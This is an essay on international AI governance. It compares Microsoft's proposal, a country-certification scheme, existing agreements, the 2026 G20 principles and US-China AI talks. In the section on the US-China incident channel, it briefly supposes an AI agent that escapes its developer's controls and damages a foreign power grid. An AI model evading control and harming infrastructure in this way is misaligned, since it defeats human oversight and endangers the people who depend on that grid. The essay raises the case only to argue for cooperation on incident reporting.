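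Goals also cause less trouble at home, because a government can often accept one without changing its laws. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change kept its legal obligations few so that the United States could join without a vote in the Senate, according to Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*

Even a sincere shared goal may not change what governments do. Suppose two countries are each deciding whether to delay a risky AI system. If both delay, each gains 10. If both race, each gets 0. If only one delays, it falls behind and loses 20, while the other gains 5. Both countries do best if both delay, so they share a goal. But if a country thinks the other will delay with probability p, it can expect to gain 10p − 20(1 − p) by delaying and 5p by racing. Delaying is the better choice only if p is above 0.8.

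Two governments that are each 70% sure the other will delay would therefore both race, although neither wants to. If inspections raised their confidence to 90%, both would delay. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a promise can be worth much more once somebody can check it.

### Microsoft's three outcomes and four functions

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) starts with the results that international governance should achieve and works back to the institutions. It proposes three outcomes:

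- Countries jointly manage the most severe risks, such as AI that speeds up the development of biological weapons.
- National regulations fit together across borders.
- People everywhere share in AI's benefits and can take part in developing it.

Microsoft derives four functions from these three outcomes: monitoring and managing global risks, setting common standards and helping countries apply them consistently, building scientific consensus, and widening access to resources such as computing power and training. Scientific consensus supports all three outcomes, because countries that measure a danger differently will struggle to control it together or to write compatible rules about it.

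Because Microsoft starts from outcomes, it can borrow features from several organisations instead of copying one. But the outcomes are broad and can conflict. Giving researchers everywhere access to the most capable models would spread the benefits and could also help someone build a weapon. Microsoft accepts that developers may have to release such models carefully. This puts safety ahead of access for these models, but it does not settle who decides when a model is safe enough to share.

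The plan for severe risks is much more specific. National AI safety institutes would agree on how to test for dangerous abilities. A developer would have to notify its home government before training a highly capable model, and any company renting out a very large amount of computing power would have to report the rental. Governments would then compare the two sets of reports. For example, if a French developer rented chips in Norway and only the Norwegian cloud company filed a report, officials would know which developer to question. Banks already have similar duties to know their customers, which help governments trace laundered money.

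Later, governments could license cloud companies and require them to check that customers have met the international safety standards. The scheme depends on measuring computing power, so it shares the weaknesses of compute thresholds. Microsoft thought direct tests of capability might eventually replace those thresholds.

Microsoft has a commercial interest in the plan. It sells AI and computing power around the world, so compatible rules would cut its costs, and it could afford a cloud licence more easily than a small competitor. The plan also keeps oversight of each company with its home government. However, the reporting duties would fall on Microsoft's own cloud business. Microsoft's commercial interest is a good reason to examine the licensing proposal closely, but the matching of reports would be useful whoever suggested it.

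### How five organisations turn aims into practice

Microsoft asked outside experts to write case studies of existing international bodies. The table covers five of these bodies.

| Organisation | Shared aim | How it works | What a country risks by falling short |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Safe flights between countries | Experts draft standards, national regulators apply them, and ICAO audits the countries | Other countries restrict its airlines |
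| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Peaceful nuclear technology without more weapons | Countries declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations | Action by the UN Security Council |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | An agreed account of climate science | Volunteer scientists assess published research | Nothing, since it sets no duties |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Less money laundering and terrorist financing | It sets standards, and members review one another | A poor reputation and lost business |
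| Financial Stability Board (FSB) | A stable financial system | It watches for new dangers and coordinates responses | Mostly a poor reputation |

ICAO cannot ground an airline. Its standards are effective largely because countries can close their markets. In 2021 the American aviation regulator decided that Mexico's safety oversight fell short of ICAO's standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones until the regulator restored Mexico's rating in 2023. This gave Mexico a strong reason to improve without an order from an international court.

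The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) was not created by a treaty, yet Microsoft considers its peer reviews quick and effective. When FATF publicly lists a country for weak controls, foreign banks tend to ask more questions before moving money there. A similar list for AI might worry a small country that hosts data centres for foreign developers. It would worry the United States or China much less, because their customers have few other places to buy the best models.

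The IAEA does the most to verify compliance, using inspections, samples, cameras and satellite images. It also offers countries help with nuclear power, which gives them something in return for accepting inspectors. But checking what a country has declared can miss what it hasn't. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors missed a secret weapons programme that Iraq ran alongside its declared nuclear activities. An AI inspectorate that visited only registered data centres could also miss work done at unregistered ones.

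The IPCC shares evidence without telling governments what to do with it. Microsoft thinks it works best when governments ask the questions and scientists answer them. AI would be harder to assess in this way. Climate scientists publish most of their data, while much of the best evidence about frontier models belongs to the companies that build them. The IPCC's full assessments also take more than five years, so an AI report on that schedule would describe obsolete models.

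International banking standards and FATF's rules were in place before the 2008 financial crisis, but they were not enough. Governments created the FSB in 2009, partly to look for dangers that existing standards didn't cover. AI governance needs that function at least as much, because AI's dangers change faster than banking's.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, August 2023) proposed an International AI Organization modelled on the international bodies that set standards for aviation (ICAO), shipping (IMO) and preventing money laundering (FATF). The organisation would certify countries, and each country's own regulator would oversee its companies. Two of the paper's twelve authors worked at Microsoft.

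Suppose Canada requires safety tests for frontier models and has a competent regulator to enforce the requirement. The organisation would certify Canada. If another country had no such law, Canada could ban imports of goods made with its AI and stop selling it specialised chips. After a transition period, Canada might have to keep these restrictions in its law to remain certified.

This last condition is clever because it would make punishment automatic. Countries usually find it hard to punish a rule-breaker because each hopes that others will bear the burden. Here, they would have to act together to avoid imposing the punishment. Certification would also protect company secrets better than international inspections of laboratories, and a country without its own experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

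Import bans would be hard to apply to AI. A car designed with help from an uncertified country's chatbot looks like any other car, so customs officers would have to rely on the manufacturer's records. They could check shipments of chips much more easily. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries outside it, but it covered a short list of chemicals that officials could identify.

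The larger problem is that if the organisation refused to certify the United States or China, every certified country would have to choose between losing a major supplier of AI and breaking its own rule. The proposal is therefore much better suited to stopping small countries from becoming havens for careless developers than to restraining the two leading powers. It also leaves out military AI, where Trager and colleagues expected slower progress.

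They wanted governments to agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a summit and leave its detailed standards until later. They acknowledged that certification could begin only once countries agreed on minimum standards. Trade restrictions could help enforce such an agreement, but governments would still have to reach it.

### One organisation or many?

Cihon and colleagues compared the advantages of one central body with those of many separate ones, using the history of trade, climate and other agreements. They didn't assess any particular design for AI.

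A central body can stop agreements from working against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace chemicals that destroy ozone with hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Nobody had the authority to reconcile ozone policy with climate policy, and governments took almost three decades to agree on a correction. A central body also saves poorer countries from sending scarce experts to dozens of meetings.

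The main drawbacks are delay and brittleness. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. In the trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. This comparison exaggerates the effect of having more members, because the later talks also covered services, patents and much else. But the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, which makes the six-month target for an AI organisation look optimistic.

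Relying on a single central body is risky. Companies that want to influence the rules have only one place to lobby, and a public failure could discredit later attempts at collaboration. For example, an International AI Organization that adopted a poor compute threshold might lock that mistake into the law of every certified country. Cihon and colleagues conclude that an inadequate central structure could be worse than fragmentation, though they favour a well-designed one that covers a manageable set of issues.

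They also found that negotiators of environmental treaties had avoided trade measures for fear of breaking World Trade Organization rules. This matters a great deal for an organisation whose main tool would be trade restrictions. Trager and colleagues anticipated the problem and added an appendix on international trade law.

A strict agreement usually attracts fewer members, while a loose one attracts more but requires less of them. Governments can partly avoid this trade-off by giving the four tasks to different groups. Nearly every country could join a body that shares evidence, since membership would require little of them. Verification could start with the few countries that have frontier developers or large data centres. Trager and colleagues also suggest starting with a small group, and Microsoft expects a network of organisations rather than a single one.

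### Six international agreements on AI

The existing agreements mostly state goals.

| Agreement | Goal | How specific is it? | What force does it have? | Later developments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019) | Trustworthy AI that respects human rights and democratic values | Broad principles and advice to governments | Not legally binding | The OECD revised them in 2024; G20 ministers acknowledged their own version in September 2026 |
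| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics (2021) | AI that respects human dignity and rights | Mostly broad, with many areas for policy | Not legally binding | The United States has announced that it will leave UNESCO at the end of 2026 |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) | Safe, secure and trustworthy advanced AI | Eleven actions for developers | Voluntary | The OECD began collecting companies' reports in 2025 |
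| Seoul commitments (2024) | No intolerable risks from frontier AI | Companies follow set steps but choose their own thresholds | Voluntary | California and the EU now require similar plans |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Broad duties on governments | Binding on countries that ratify it, once at least five have done so | Open for signature since September 2024 |
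| UN scientific panel and global dialogue (2025) | Shared evidence and discussion | Annual scientific reports and regular meetings | Creates no duties for companies or governments | The UN scheduled dialogues for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027 |

The convention is the only one of the six that can bind governments, and its duties are among the broadest. But each government can choose whether to apply those duties directly to private companies or address the risks from companies another way, so a country could ratify it without giving a frontier developer any new instructions. It also doesn't cover national defence. The Seoul commitments relate much more closely to what frontier laboratories do, but no government can fine a company for breaking them.

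A document can also be fairly specific without being enforceable. In its recommendation, UNESCO opposes the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, but a country that does either faces no penalty under it.

The agreements have done more to make national rules compatible. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe convention both define AI in nearly the same words as the OECD does, so software that counts as AI under one should usually count under the other. Governments could go further with mutual recognition, under which each accepts the other's safety tests. The EU already has such arrangements for machinery and medical devices, and Microsoft points out that the AI Act allows them too. But if two countries set different limits on acceptable risk, a shared test won't help much, because a model could pass in one and fail in the other.

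None of the six provides for independent checks on whether a government or company has done what it promised. The OECD's system of company reports under the Hiroshima code comes closest, but it relies on companies to describe their own conduct.

### What the G20 agreed in September 2026

*The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 September 2026 that the American government would press other G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. The G20 includes most of the world's largest economies, including China and the EU. On 2 September, its ministers unanimously endorsed *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), a non-binding document proposed by the United States.

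In the G20 principles, ministers agreed to apply existing regulations to new technologies "where appropriate" and to focus new regulation on problems that existing law can't adequately address. The principles don't call on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, although The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reported that they do. The United States can cite the agreement as support for using existing regulators, while the EU can keep its AI Office and argue that existing law had left a gap.

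The principles favour goals over rules, since ministers promised to promote "performance-based and outcome-oriented standards". But the outcomes they wanted were mostly investment, innovation and adoption, and none of the document's 24 aims mentions catastrophic risk. At the same meeting, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind urged governments to set up safety testing for AI, according to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*.

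Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said countries could adopt the agreement's principles without harmonising their legal systems or standardising their regulators, as Gökkoyun (2026) reported in *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*. In a separate G20 ministerial statement (2026), members said they aimed to build "our own sovereign policy frameworks". The principles encourage voluntary cooperation and international standards, which might make some national rules more compatible, but they don't assign anyone to check what members do.

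Even this agreement took a lot of negotiation. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called it "an enormous amount of work", according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). The European Commission's Henna Virkkunen said that getting so many countries to agree wasn't easy, and pointed to dangers from rogue AI models (TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026)).

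### What the United States and China put in writing

The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, have held several rounds of talks. A 2024 meeting in Geneva produced no joint statement or rules, as Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* recounts. Later talks achieved a little more.

| Talks | What officials reported | What appeared in writing |
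|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | People should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same commitment, in both governments' accounts |
| Trump and Xi, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents | Nearly the same wording, from both governments |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | No written statement of this agreement |

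In September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China announced an "AI Dialogue". According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), these are the same dialogue, and the names differ because Trump dislikes the word "AI" and prefers "super intelligence". Xinhua, China's state news agency, confirmed both the dialogue and the incident channel in *Urgent* (2026).

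The channel could be useful even if the governments agree on little else. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes its controls and damages a Chinese power grid. Chinese officials might suspect a deliberate attack, and a call from American officials could give them the company's name and a way to stop the agent. They would still have to decide whether to believe what they were told. Neither government's announcement of the channel defines an incident, so a government could also choose not to report an embarrassing one.

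After the November meeting in Shenzhen, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a broader aim that doesn't mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

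The 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons was narrower but stronger, because it specified a particular decision and both governments published it. "Always be involved" covers far more decisions, from choosing targets to ordering spare parts, and doesn't specify how much a person must do. Both would be difficult to verify, because a satellite photograph of a missile can't show whether an officer or a program decided to launch it.

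### Do shared goals hide disagreement or lead to rules?

Critics of broad agreements can point to the Carolina Principles. Governments that disagree about whether AI needs new regulators signed the same document, and none had to change its position. Such an agreement may even do harm if the public takes it as evidence that governments have dealt with the problem.

Supporters reply that governments often need a shared goal before they can negotiate rules. Ozone is their best example. In the 1985 Vienna Convention, governments promised to protect the ozone layer but did not limit any chemical. Two years later, they agreed to binding cuts under the Montreal Protocol. Climate change is a much less encouraging example. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol that followed, and the Paris Agreement let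 each country choose its own target.

The ozone and climate efforts both began with a broad goal, so something else must explain the difference between them. Only a few companies made most of the chemicals that damaged ozone, and substitutes were feasible. Fossil fuels, by contrast, were part of almost everything people did. Frontier AI resembles the ozone case in having few producers, but governments expect far more wealth and military power from AI than they did from ozone-damaging chemicals.

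Supporters can find some encouragement in the record on AI itself. Legislators put the OECD's definition of AI into binding law within a few years. The Seoul commitments came before the EU's code of practice and California's law, both of which rely on written safety frameworks. The commitments may not have caused those rules, since some companies had already published frameworks, but they gave legislators a model that leading developers had publicly accepted.

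A goal is more likely to lead to rules if governments also decide who will do the next piece of work and when. The incident channel is therefore more likely to produce rules than the broader promise about military AI, because officials can set it up, use it and find out where it fails. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends similarly modest talks between the two countries. Senior officials and technical experts would exchange good practice on cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI, but would not discuss export controls. These talks would not settle the biggest disputes. But if Chinese and American experts had already compared how they test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, their governments could start negotiating a limit without first agreeing on what to measure.
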